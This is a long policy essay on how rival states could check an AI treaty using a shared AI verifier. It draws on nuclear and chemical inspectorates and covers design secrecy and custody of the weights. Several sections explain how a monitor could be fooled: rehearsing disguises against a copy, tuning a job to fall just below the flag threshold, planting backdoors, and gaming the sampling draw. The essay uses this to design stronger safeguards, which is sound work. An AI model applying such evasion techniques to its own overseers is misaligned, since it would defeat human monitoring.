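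Both states could contribute in kind, since they already have chips, engineers and test facilities, and neither would have to send the other money. But ITER's engineers check incoming parts for faults, not for sabotage. If B supplied the chips on which the whole verifier ran, A would have to trust those chips. Contributions in kind are therefore safer when each state supplies the equipment its own checks depend on, as in Cankaya's design, or goods the other can inspect fully, such as optical fibre and staged training examples.

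Mutual dependence would be harder to copy. If Russia stopped helping to raise the station's orbit, it would put its own cosmonauts at risk. But if B were cheating, it would gain by switching off the verifier in its data centre. The dependence would have to come from inspections in both directions, with A stopping B's checks if B stopped A's. That might restrain B as long as it worried about what A was doing in A's data centres, but it would fail once B cared more about its own secret run than about A's.

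Having each state host the other's equipment would also limit the host's leverage. B controls the electricity, the building and the visas of A's staff, and could halt inspections for months by citing safety. A and B could train the verifier together in a neutral country such as Jordan, but the job records have to stay in B's data centre to protect B's secrets. Since A also hosts B's equipment, it could answer a suspicious delay with one of its own. Neither state could then inspect the other, so the agreement should also set a deadline after which a safety closure counts as a refusal to cooperate.

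### Where the comparison fails

Partners in these facilities have little to gain by corrupting them, so even a small chance of detection is enough of a deterrent. If Russia secretly supplied ITER with a bad magnet, the reactor would work less well and Russia would have wasted its own contribution. A state that corrupted an AI verifier, by contrast, could train a model in secret and gain a military lead.

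Engineers would also tend to notice sabotage of a reactor because the damaged machine would fail, whereas a backdoor in a verifier could stay hidden. At CERN, two separate teams with different detectors, ATLAS and CMS, both found the Higgs boson in 2012, and physicists everywhere could examine their published results. Separate verifiers could provide a similar check, but outside scientists could not examine B's job records.

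The biggest difference between these projects and a shared verifier is that a verifier's results can count against one of its owners. CERN's council can discuss a budget or a repair as a problem that all its members share, but a "non-compliant" result for B implicates one owner and may benefit the other. Under the space station's rules, a dispute like this would be political, so the chair could not decide it and the governments would have to consult. The station's partners have shared a machine for decades under those rules, but they have never had to use them to decide whether a partner broke a treaty.

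Like the space station, a verifier produces a shared benefit, since both states are safer if neither trains a forbidden model. But the states face a prisoner's dilemma, because each may gain by secretly training such a model while the other complies. The station's partners don't have this problem, since none of them can use the station while secretly destroying it.

The history of these facilities is better evidence that rivals can keep a joint facility running than that they can start one while they are still hostile. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev promoted what became ITER at their 1985 summit, as relations between their countries were starting to improve. Russia accepted the invitation to join the space station in December 1993, two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Both projects later survived much worse relations, but by then the partners had built hardware, trained staff and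 spent years working together.

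## Placing the verifier under an international body

The two rival states could hand the verifier to an international body instead of running it themselves. The body's permanent technical staff would operate the verifier inside both states' data centres and report its verdicts to both governments. Neither state would then have to trust the other's engineers. But international bodies rely on governments for money, staff and access to evidence. If this one relied mostly on one of the two states, the other would have little reason to accept its verdicts.

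### The nuclear and chemical inspectorates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), created in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Baker explains that states declare how much material they have and where it is, and that inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has enforced the ban on chemical weapons since 1997 and has about 100 inspectors.

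The OPCW is the closer precedent for A and B because the chemical weapons ban binds the United States, Russia and China. OPCW inspectors confirmed that Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The IAEA's fullest inspections apply to countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China have not, and each chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection.

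The inspectors' question was easier, though. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

International inspectors already use some AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an IAEA system that collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. AI software ranks the items by likely relevance to inspections, and analysts then confirm or discard each one. An AI verifier would have a much more consequential role, because its verdicts could start an international dispute.

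### Who gives the orders

The body would first need a mandate listing the questions it may answer. "Did this data centre run an undeclared training job above the limit?" leaves fairly little room for politics, unlike "Is this model dangerous?" But a narrow mandate would go out of date sooner. The OPCW's procedures from 1997 still largely work, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whereas AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

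A governing board of member states would then supervise the secretariat. The IAEA's board has 35 members and decides most questions by simple majority. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China were among the three against. The OPCW's council has 41 members and needs a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. Members can lose their seats, as Russia did in 2023 when it failed to win re-election. China would probably reject similar rules for an AI verifier, since the United States has more allies to vote with it.

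If A and B each had a veto, neither could be outvoted, but B could block an inspection of its own data centre. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member may demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the visit goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. A board of A, B and several neutral states could use the same rule for inspections.

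Any OPCW member can demand a challenge inspection, but apparently none ever has. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to use this right when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. They suggest that an unusual pattern of computing should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Whoever set the threshold for "unusual" would then have much of the power that the accuser has now.

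A state that can't control the board may still be able to remove the person in charge. In April 2002 OPCW members dismissed the organisation's first director-general, José Bustani, at the request of the United States, its largest funder. Forty-eight states voted for the dismissal, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. Bustani said the United States objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons ban, which would have sent his inspectors there before the 2003 war. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get the job back.

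### Staff, money and equipment

Arms-control inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years and already loses experienced people as a result. An AI inspectorate could borrow engineers from governments, as the IAEA does with "cost-free experts", whose own governments pay them. But an engineer who expects to return to a job in A's government may hesitate to report something that embarrasses A.

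Low pay also makes bribery easier. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reported that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The maximum reward is more than 150 years' pay for an inspector at the top of the range. Iran responded to the offer by telling the IAEA how important it was to keep its information confidential.

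Senior appointments also cause disputes. In November 2026, Ukraine protested a plan by the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, to make Alexey Ferapontov head of the nuclear energy department, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine protests IAEA Chief Grossi's plan to appoint Russian official as deputy* (2026). Ferapontov is a senior Russian nuclear regulator under Ukrainian sanctions. *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026) reports that Grossi defended the choice as a routine personnel matter.

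Grossi was also running for UN secretary-general, and Russia can veto candidates for that post. Lippold's blog post *Have Our International Organizations Lost Their Minds?* (2026) connects the two. There is no public evidence of a bargain, and a separate IAEA department carries out the inspections. But the head of an AI inspectorate could face the same suspicion if A or B can block their next job.

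The OPCW's finances show how much one member can disrupt an inspectorate by not paying. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported on 23 November that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Its director-general planned to pause operations in December, and work to destroy banned munitions in Syria was at risk. A month earlier, Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, described limits on American funds for two leading inspection agencies.

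If states A and B each paid half the cost of an AI inspectorate, it would lose half its funding whenever one of them failed to pay. They could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance into a fund that neither could withdraw from alone. The fund would have to be large, because employing 91 engineers at $1 million a year each would cost as much as the entire annual budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

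The country that hosts the secretariat has to keep other states' spies out and must not spy on the secretariat itself. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after finding Wi-Fi hacking equipment in their car, which was parked beside the OPCW's headquarters. Inspectors also need legal immunity when they travel. The chemical weapons treaty gives its inspectors protections much like those of diplomats, and forbids the inspected state from seizing their papers, samples or approved equipment. An AI agreement would have to extend that protection to the verifier's weights and logs.

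Immunity can't protect against equipment that is compromised before it arrives. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspectors' equipment in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An AI inspectorate would be more exposed to such tampering than the IAEA or the OPCW, because it would need many advanced chips and probably a model derived from an American or Chinese one. It could buy chips from both countries and run every check on both kinds, as Cankaya's design does with its separate clusters, but it would again have to decide what to do when the results differ.

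### The right to evidence

Krawec sorts the IAEA's information into what the inspected state provides, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including public sources and tips from other states. Much of the agency's strength comes from comparing the three. But inspectors can collect information only where a government lets them go, and Iran has kept them out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025.

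An international inspectorate for AI would also depend on states for tips about secret sites. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that governments have given the IAEA satellite images and documents about undeclared nuclear work in Iran. Information from governments also led the agency to demand a special inspection in North Korea. An AI inspectorate would have no satellites of its own, so it would rely on A's intelligence to find a secret data centre in B, and it couldn't know what A had left out.

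Krawec examined 24 IAEA tools and asked whether each could work for AI. One AI version would be a compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory and cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because it requires a central body with the power to compel companies to report. Independent researchers could start a public database of AI developments without anyone's permission, but it would contain no job records.

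### What 99 verification mechanisms reveal

At an Uppsala University event in April 2026, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed 99 arrangements for checking compliance with arms-control agreements made between 1959 and 2015 for *Who Watches?*. States inspected each other in 58 of the 61 arrangements that belonged to two-party agreements. Of the arrangements in agreements with more parties, 53% relied on mutual inspection, 26% on a body the treaty created and 21% on an existing outside body. Institutions carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although they handled only about a fifth of all arrangements.

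These figures suggest that a treaty between only the United States and China would normally rely on mutual inspection. They don't show that mutual inspection works better for two parties. Many of the two-party treaties were between Washington and Moscow, which both had plenty of inspectors and intelligence and were unwilling to let outsiders near their missiles. Smaller countries often have no inspectors to send, so they need an institution to inspect for them, whether or not it is more credible than mutual inspection.

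The count also gives equal weight to rules that were never used and rules that inspectors used every week. It leaves out negotiations that failed because the two sides couldn't agree on who should inspect. The 99 arrangements are not independent, since a single treaty can contain several. Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements and Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33, and neither team explains the difference.

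Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments start with two-party agreements on overseeing AI laboratories and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, using the same database, think exchanges between two states will be insufficient and want a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. They also found that institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Remote monitoring would suit an AI verifier that runs continuously.

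### Who would control the analysis

No international body inspects AI today. The UN has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which presented its first annual report in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel assesses evidence for policymakers but does not conduct inspections.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate that would do its own analysis, as the IAEA does. Daley describes a narrower body for the United States and China, a technical secretariat that both would govern. The two states would declare large training runs in advance, and the secretariat would compare records of chip use with lists of chips and data from other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat would ask for access to the site. It would control the analysis, while the two governments would agree beforehand on what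 counts as a serious breach and what the consequences should be. An AI verifier would fit naturally into this plan.

However, a secretariat would need someone to deal with in each capital. Asia Society finds that neither government yet has an organisation that combines expertise in testing models with security powers and access to top leaders.

Scher and colleagues, whose institute also published Cankaya's design, propose leaving the analysis to the states. Their draft agreement would create a technical body under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would appoint the body's director-general and could recall them. Its members would pay the regular budget, and each could veto the body's decisions. The body would have to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both countries, which would each make their own assessment. A third country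 that joined would therefore be revealing its secrets to the United States and China.

The draft has two further problems for a shared verifier. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of themselves. The draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the jointly trained verifier in the earlier example would need about six times that many. The technical body could grant an exception, but either country could veto it.

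Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, where the analysis would run on machines that both states had checked. An international body could employ the operators, but both states would still have to trust the machines. The body could have a smaller role in Cankaya's design, as owner of the third cluster in the audit environment, which would need only a small staff. It could not overrule either state, but it could block a result by withholding its agreement.

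*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes verification without an international body or new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. Rival states have hosted each other's inspectors before. For thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

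Each country's inspectors would control their own analysis, unless they directed a company's own AI agents to search its records for violations, as Choussat and Khoja suggest they might. If A's inspectors in B relied on an AI that B had built, B would effectively control what they found. The inspectors could bring their own AI, but A's AI would then read B's secrets, which the audit environment is supposed to prevent.

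### Plan A and its critics

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario of how it thinks governments should handle advanced AI. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability. Other countries join mainly as observers with little real voting power.

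Auditors from both countries would analyse what happens in the licensed data centres. Outsiders could check some of it too, because leading companies would have to publish their algorithms (hardlyworking1, *Executive summary*). But data centres that serve customers would stay private (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). The data centre in B is said to be one of these, so publishing algorithms wouldn't reveal whether it was secretly training a model. The auditors would still need something like an AI verifier to find out.

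*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real procedure for settling disagreements between governments. In the scenario, a training practice becomes unacceptable when most nations, weighted by "bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The critic expects China to reject any arrangement in which other countries could outvote it. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that open research would be an improvement on the present even without one. That may be true, but someone still has to decide what a verifier should flag before it can examine any records.

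The missing procedure matters more because, under Plan A, each country could destroy much of the other's computing power if the agreement broke down. The critic points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles. A dangerous AI project might show up only as a disagreement among experts. A disputed verdict from an AI verifier would also be only a disagreement among experts, which would be a poor reason to destroy a rival's data centres.

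Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* disputes Plan A's political feasibility, arguing that it expects the United States to direct private companies as forcefully as China can, and China to accept American-style independent audits. Friedman also disputes the description of the plan's checks as "trustless", since both countries would still have to trust the declarations of existing chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. According to Friedman, the members of the scenario's team themselves individually give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

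### Who keeps the technological lead?

Friedman's main objection, which applies to all these proposals, is that an inspectorate can find out whether a state is obeying a limit but can't make the limit worth accepting. If A is ahead, it might not accept an agreement that let B catch up, while B would see one that preserved A's lead as an attempt to hold it back. Daley agrees that verification can't create a common interest in restraint. He adds that a state that expected its lead to bring lasting dominance would have no reason to accept monitoring.

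The Plan A author who answered the critique replied that the country falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. That helps explain why China might agree, but not why the United States would. Choussat and Khoja offer a better argument for the United States to agree. They say AI companies' secrets already leak through departing employees, published research and espionage, so the leader would be giving up an advantage it was going to lose anyway. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their draft, but consider a race to superintelligence even worse.

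Both arguments depend on what American leaders believe. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind. That lead matters little if progress is gradual and secrets leak quickly. But if AI systems soon start rapidly improving their successors, six months could be decisive, and a leader who expected that might refuse any limit, no matter how neutral the inspectors were. The same leader might accept a limit after concluding that the race itself was too dangerous.

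A less ambitious agreement would avoid part of the problem. Under Daley's plan, the states could declare their large training runs without having to cap them, so A could keep its lead while B gained some advance warning. Friedman also favours starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, with a third party settling disputes. An international secretariat could begin by checking that the declarations were complete, which would require far less access to secret research than enforcing a shared limit on capability.

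## Publishing or withholding the verifier's design

An international inspectorate would still have to persuade both states that its verifier was trustworthy. A and B could instead publish the design, so that each could build and inspect its own copy without having to trust anyone else.

If both states fix everything that affects rounding, their two copies of the verifier will give the same verdict on the same record. This avoids the disagreements between separately built verifiers, but the second copy will miss whatever the first one misses.

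### What the states could publish

A verifier has several parts, and the states could publish some and withhold others.

| Part | Inspecting state (A) | Inspected state (B) | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware plans | Can compare the installed device with the plans | Can check the device for radios or hidden memory | Can build copies and look for flaws, but can't see what B has installed |
| Source code | Can rebuild the program and compare hashes | Can confirm what leaves the audit environment, and learns which checks to expect | Can find and report mistakes |
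| Training data | Can search for planted examples, but reveals which disguises it knows | Can look for bias against it, but may expose its own methods | Can retrain the verifier, and may learn how to hide a training run |
| Weights | Can test the verifier freely, but loses any surprise | Can rerun a disputed verdict, and can rehearse | Can measure error rates, and can rehearse too |
| Decision thresholds | Can show that an accusation followed a fixed rule | Knows how much suspicion it can arouse without consequences | Can judge whether a verdict followed the rule |
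| Choice of samples | Loses the inspection's value if B learns the choice early | Can confirm afterwards that A didn't aim at its secrets | Can check the draw afterwards |

Source code has an advantage over human inspectors. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that both sides can inspect code "down to the byte" and design it to remember nothing beyond what the job requires. Inspecting a model's weights in the same way reveals much less.

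Training data is the hardest part to publish. A's best examples might come from spying on B, and B's might resemble its own military work. Publishing them all would also give every other government a collection of disguised activities, each labelled by whether it breaks the rules.

States must know the treaty limits they have to obey, such as a maximum size for a training run. A and B would also have to agree on the estimated chance of a violation at which the verifier flags a record, say 30%. But if B can also see the verifier's estimates, it can adjust a forbidden job until the estimate drops to 29%.

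### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now say more generally that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. It is better to rely on a secret key than on a secret design because designs leak and are slow to replace, while an army can change a key in moments.

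The principle works for ciphers because knowing the method barely helps without the key. An opponent with an exact copy of the machine would still have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys to try.

Rivals have shared a security design on this basis before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive weapons information. The Soviet Union could copy the idea without learning the codes for any American weapon.

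An AI verifier has no obvious equivalent of the key. One could treat the weights as the key and publish the rest, but weights are much harder to replace. Choosing a new key takes almost no time, while retraining the verifier in the earlier example would take about 4.2 million chip-hours. A new key also makes everything an opponent learned about the old one worthless, whereas a verifier retrained on similar data would probably keep many of its old blind spots, so a disguise that fooled the last version might well fool the next.

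Kerckhoffs's principle still suits the rest of the system. The hash commitments, the network taps and the comparison of results should all work even if B knows their full design. If any of them depends on B not knowing something, A should assume that B will eventually learn it.

### Rehearsing against a copy

The strongest reason for secrecy is that a state with a copy of the verifier can test disguises before an inspection. Suppose that any one disguise has a 1% chance of fooling the verifier. A state that tried one in a real inspection would have a 99% chance of being caught. With a private copy, it can try 300 disguises at no risk, and if the attempts are independent, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The verifier will then pass that disguise every time, because it always gives the same verdict on the same record.

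Harack similarly argues that a state that knows the content of the tests can "teach to the test" and produce computations that pass while defying the purpose of the rules. Publishing some tests could also reveal dangerous information. For example, a test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may have to contain some of that knowledge.

Cankaya accepts that attackers can practise on replicas of his system, and expects them to attempt only what has worked reliably in practice runs. He still favours letting outsiders attack the design openly. A cheat would then need a flaw that none of them had found, and would have to defeat every layer of the system at once, on every attempt. This is a good argument for publishing the designs of the taps and the audit environment, where engineers can repair reported flaws. It is weaker for the AI model, because retraining the model to recognise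 one disguise doesn't show how many others would still fool it.

Secrecy may also fail, because B may already have the weights. If A and B trained the verifier together and each kept a copy, hiding it from the public wouldn't stop B from rehearsing, and would exclude independent researchers who might have found the same weakness and told A. Withholding the weights makes sense only if B doesn't have them, either because A built its own verifier or because neither state can use the joint one alone.

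B has good reason to object to a secret verifier, since it might be rigged to accuse B or to leak information. Software can meet part of this objection. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the participants inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them, while each kept its own data secret. The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a feature of commercial chips that shields a calculation from the machine's owner. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break in.

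### The Princeton information barrier

Researchers at Princeton University have gone further than most in publishing the design of an information barrier, the pass-or-fail device for checking nuclear warheads. In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser (2021) observe that earlier devices mostly used unique hardware and software. They argue for a common toolkit that many people have tested intensively.

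The first Princeton prototype, built in 2015, used a small commercial board called Red Pitaya. Its software was open source, but the processor and the board's circuit were proprietary, so nobody outside the manufacturers could inspect the whole machine. Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, for the second prototype. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip, and enthusiasts had already reconstructed its full circuit from photographs.

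The device compares an object's gamma rays with a template, which is a stored measurement of an object that both sides accept as genuine. A detector records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and the software sorts them into twelve energy ranges. It then calculates

χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*,

where *Mᵢ* is the number of gamma rays measured in range *i* and *Tᵢ* is the number in the template. If the template has 10,000 in one range and the object gives 10,300, that range adds 9 to the total. A high total means a poor match.

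Kütt and Glaser used radioactive sources in place of warheads. Their "genuine" object was a weak cobalt-60 source, and their "fake" was the same source with a little caesium-137 added. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of totals were clearly separate. They set the pass-fail threshold at 100 but called it arbitrary. In a real inspection the two governments would have to negotiate the threshold, since raising it would pass more fakes and lowering it would reject more genuine warheads.

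Kütt and Glaser published their software, their measurements and the circuit diagrams of the two cards they had built for the computer. Britain and Norway had also released the software and circuit diagrams of their device. Publishing a design does not show that the chip in the machine matches it. Kütt and Glaser therefore planned to examine chips with high-resolution X-rays or to confirm their age, since a manufacturer in the 1970s could hardly have planted a backdoor against a warhead inspection that nobody had yet designed.

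A and B could use the same argument about age. If they started from an AI model whose weights were public before anyone proposed the agreement, it would be unlikely to contain a backdoor aimed at the agreement's records. But the model would be less capable than newer ones, and any retraining would create a new opportunity to insert a backdoor.

An AI verifier differs from the Princeton device in size and in what a cheat has to fake. The Princeton software is about 4,000 bytes long, short enough for one person to read. A verifier with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 50 million times larger. A host could rehearse against a copy of the Princeton device, but its fake would still have to emit the right gamma rays in all twelve ranges, which probably means finding suitable radioactive material, whereas B would only have to rewrite code and records to fool an AI verifier.

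The template in the Princeton design cannot be published, because it contains information about the warhead. Glaser has proposed storing it on punched cards and laying public masks over them. A mask has holes that expose chosen features, such as the total count in one energy range, and covers everything else. The host could start with a mask that reveals almost nothing and agree to more holes later. B could disclose its job records similarly, such as by revealing each job's chip count and hours but not its code.

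### What the nuclear inspectorate keeps secret

The IAEA publishes its rules but protects what it learns by applying them. Anyone can read its standard inspection agreements and the quantities of material it treats as significant, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb allowing for manufacturing losses. The agency keeps states' declarations, facility design details and individual inspection results confidential. Member states receive a detailed annual report on inspections, and the public gets a summary.

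A state could use the published figure to plan a diversion of 7 kilograms, but it would not know which containers the inspectors would measure. Inspectors commonly get a list of items from the operator and then pick some at random. The Princeton researchers could publish everything, including their measurements, because they had never worked with a secret object. If a government used their device on real warheads, it would have to protect the measurements much as the IAEA does.

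### An open design with unpredictable samples

A and B could follow the IAEA's pattern by publishing the hardware plans, source code and rules, while keeping the choice of samples unpredictable until B has committed to its records. They would still have to settle who chooses the samples, since B would avoid records that show a violation and A could target B's most valuable secrets.

They can choose together, much as they would set the random numbers for joint training. They first number B's 2.4 million daily chip-hours from 0 to 2,399,999. After B has handed over the hash commitments to its records, the draw goes as follows:

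1. A secretly picks a random number, say 1,731,204, and B picks 902,991.
2. Each gives the other a hash commitment to its number, with random characters mixed in to prevent guessing.
3. Once both have the commitments, they reveal the numbers and check them against the hashes.
4. They add the numbers, which gives 2,634,195. This is above the range, so they subtract 2,400,000 and get 234,195. The record covering that chip-hour goes to the audit environment.

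B had to commit before it saw A's number. If A's number is truly random, every total is equally likely whatever B picked. The same is true if B's number is random, so only one state has to be honest for the total to be random. To draw 5,000 samples at once, the states would pick much longer numbers and feed the sum into a public formula that turns it into a list. Anyone could repeat the calculation afterwards. Each commitment should include the name of the state that made it, so that B can't copy A's. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Manuel Blum, who described in 1981 how two people who distrust each other could toss a coin by telephone.

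The procedure's weak point is the step where the two states reveal their numbers. If A reveals first, B can work out the sample before anyone else and, if it includes an incriminating record, refuse to reveal its own number. In the earlier example, a sample of 5,000 left B a 5% chance of escaping detection. If every refusal led to a fresh draw and B could refuse nine times, that chance would rise to about 40%. A could abuse the same rule by refusing until the sample included a record it wanted to read.

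A refusal should therefore carry a fixed penalty. If B doesn't reveal its number by a deadline, the agreement could count this as a failed check, just as if B had failed to produce the data. If A refuses, it could lose that inspection. Machines sometimes lose data, so each state could also leave a sealed copy of its number with a third party, to be opened only after a missed deadline. Refusing would then achieve nothing unless the third party was helping the state that refused. Some protection of this kind is necessary. The computer scientist Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties can't produce a perfectly fair coin toss if either may walk away partway through.

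Random sampling stops B from cleaning up only the records it expects A to read, but it doesn't stop a rehearsed disguise that works on every record. Such a disguise also defeats the 3/*n* limit. The states could make rehearsal harder by training several different verifiers and letting the joint random number decide which one reads each record. If a disguise fooled nine out of ten verifiers, and the sample included ten disguised records, there would be a 65% chance that at least one went to the verifier that wasn't fooled. But B could rehearse against all ten if their weights were public. A would probably do better to publish nearly everything but use one secret verifier of its own. B would accept this only if the audit environment strictly limited what that verifier could send out.

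### How export rules treat published models

Export law gives A and B another reason to publish, because both American and Chinese rules are easier on technology that is already public.

China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) published a draft in October that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. Public comments closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it.

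According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the model had at least 2 trillion weights, or it ranked among the ten most capable in the world. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in the top ten but would be exempt because its weights are public, while the draft would cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed and has more than 2 trillion weights.

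The jointly trained verifier in the earlier example, with 100 billion weights and 6 × 10²⁴ training operations, would fall well below the first two limits. Its training data might cause more trouble. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence. A Chinese verifier trained on military job records could fall under either ban.

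How China supplied the verifier would also matter. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not giving foreigners access through a website or app. The draft would therefore cover a Chinese verifier installed in an American data centre if the verifier was restricted. However, the ministry told Xinhua that open-source releases, joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards would qualify for automatic licences. Those licences would cover much of what a published verifier needs.

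The United States has no comparable list in force for AI models, but it has tried one. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, introduced a rule on the weights of advanced closed models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to any country, and did not cover open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

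The US government can still act against a single unpublished model at short notice. In a secret letter on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic then withdrew both models for all users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a power to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. The Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

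The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The controls had also covered "deemed exports", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A deemed export occurs when a foreign national receives controlled technology inside the United States. If a similar order covered an unpublished verifier, American engineers would need a licence to show it to their Chinese colleagues, even in Nevada.

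Export law wouldn't prevent an agreement, because two governments that wanted a shared verifier could license it themselves. But if the verifier's design stayed unpublished, each new version might need approval from both export offices, and either government could delay an update it disliked without openly breaking the agreement. A and B could avoid this by writing a standing licence for the verifier, its spare parts and its updates into the agreement.

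## Who holds the weights

If A and B keep the verifier's weights unpublished, someone has to store them and load them into the audit environment for each inspection. Custody has to prevent three harms. A state that copies the weights can practice hiding violations from the verifier in private. A state that tampers with them can make the verifier miss violations. Anyone who deletes the weights, or refuses to hand them over, can stop the others from using the verifier.

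Protecting the weights against one harm can make another worse. Keeping ten copies in ten cities, rather than one in a vault, makes the weights almost impossible to destroy but gives a thief ten places to try. Copying is the hardest harm to undo. The states can replace an altered file or restart a stopped verifier, but if B has copied the weights, A can never be sure that B has deleted every copy. The example verifier's 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

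### Three custody arrangements

| Arrangement | Copying | Tampering | Denial of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy for each state | Both states can rehearse from the start | Each can compare the installed file with its own | Neither can destroy the other's copy |
| One neutral custodian | A state must bribe or hack the custodian to get a copy | The custodian could swap the file, but both states have the approved hash | The custodian or its host country can withhold the file |
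| Encrypted copies with a split key | Nobody can read the weights until enough key holders agree | Each state can compare the encrypted files | Key holders can refuse to take part |

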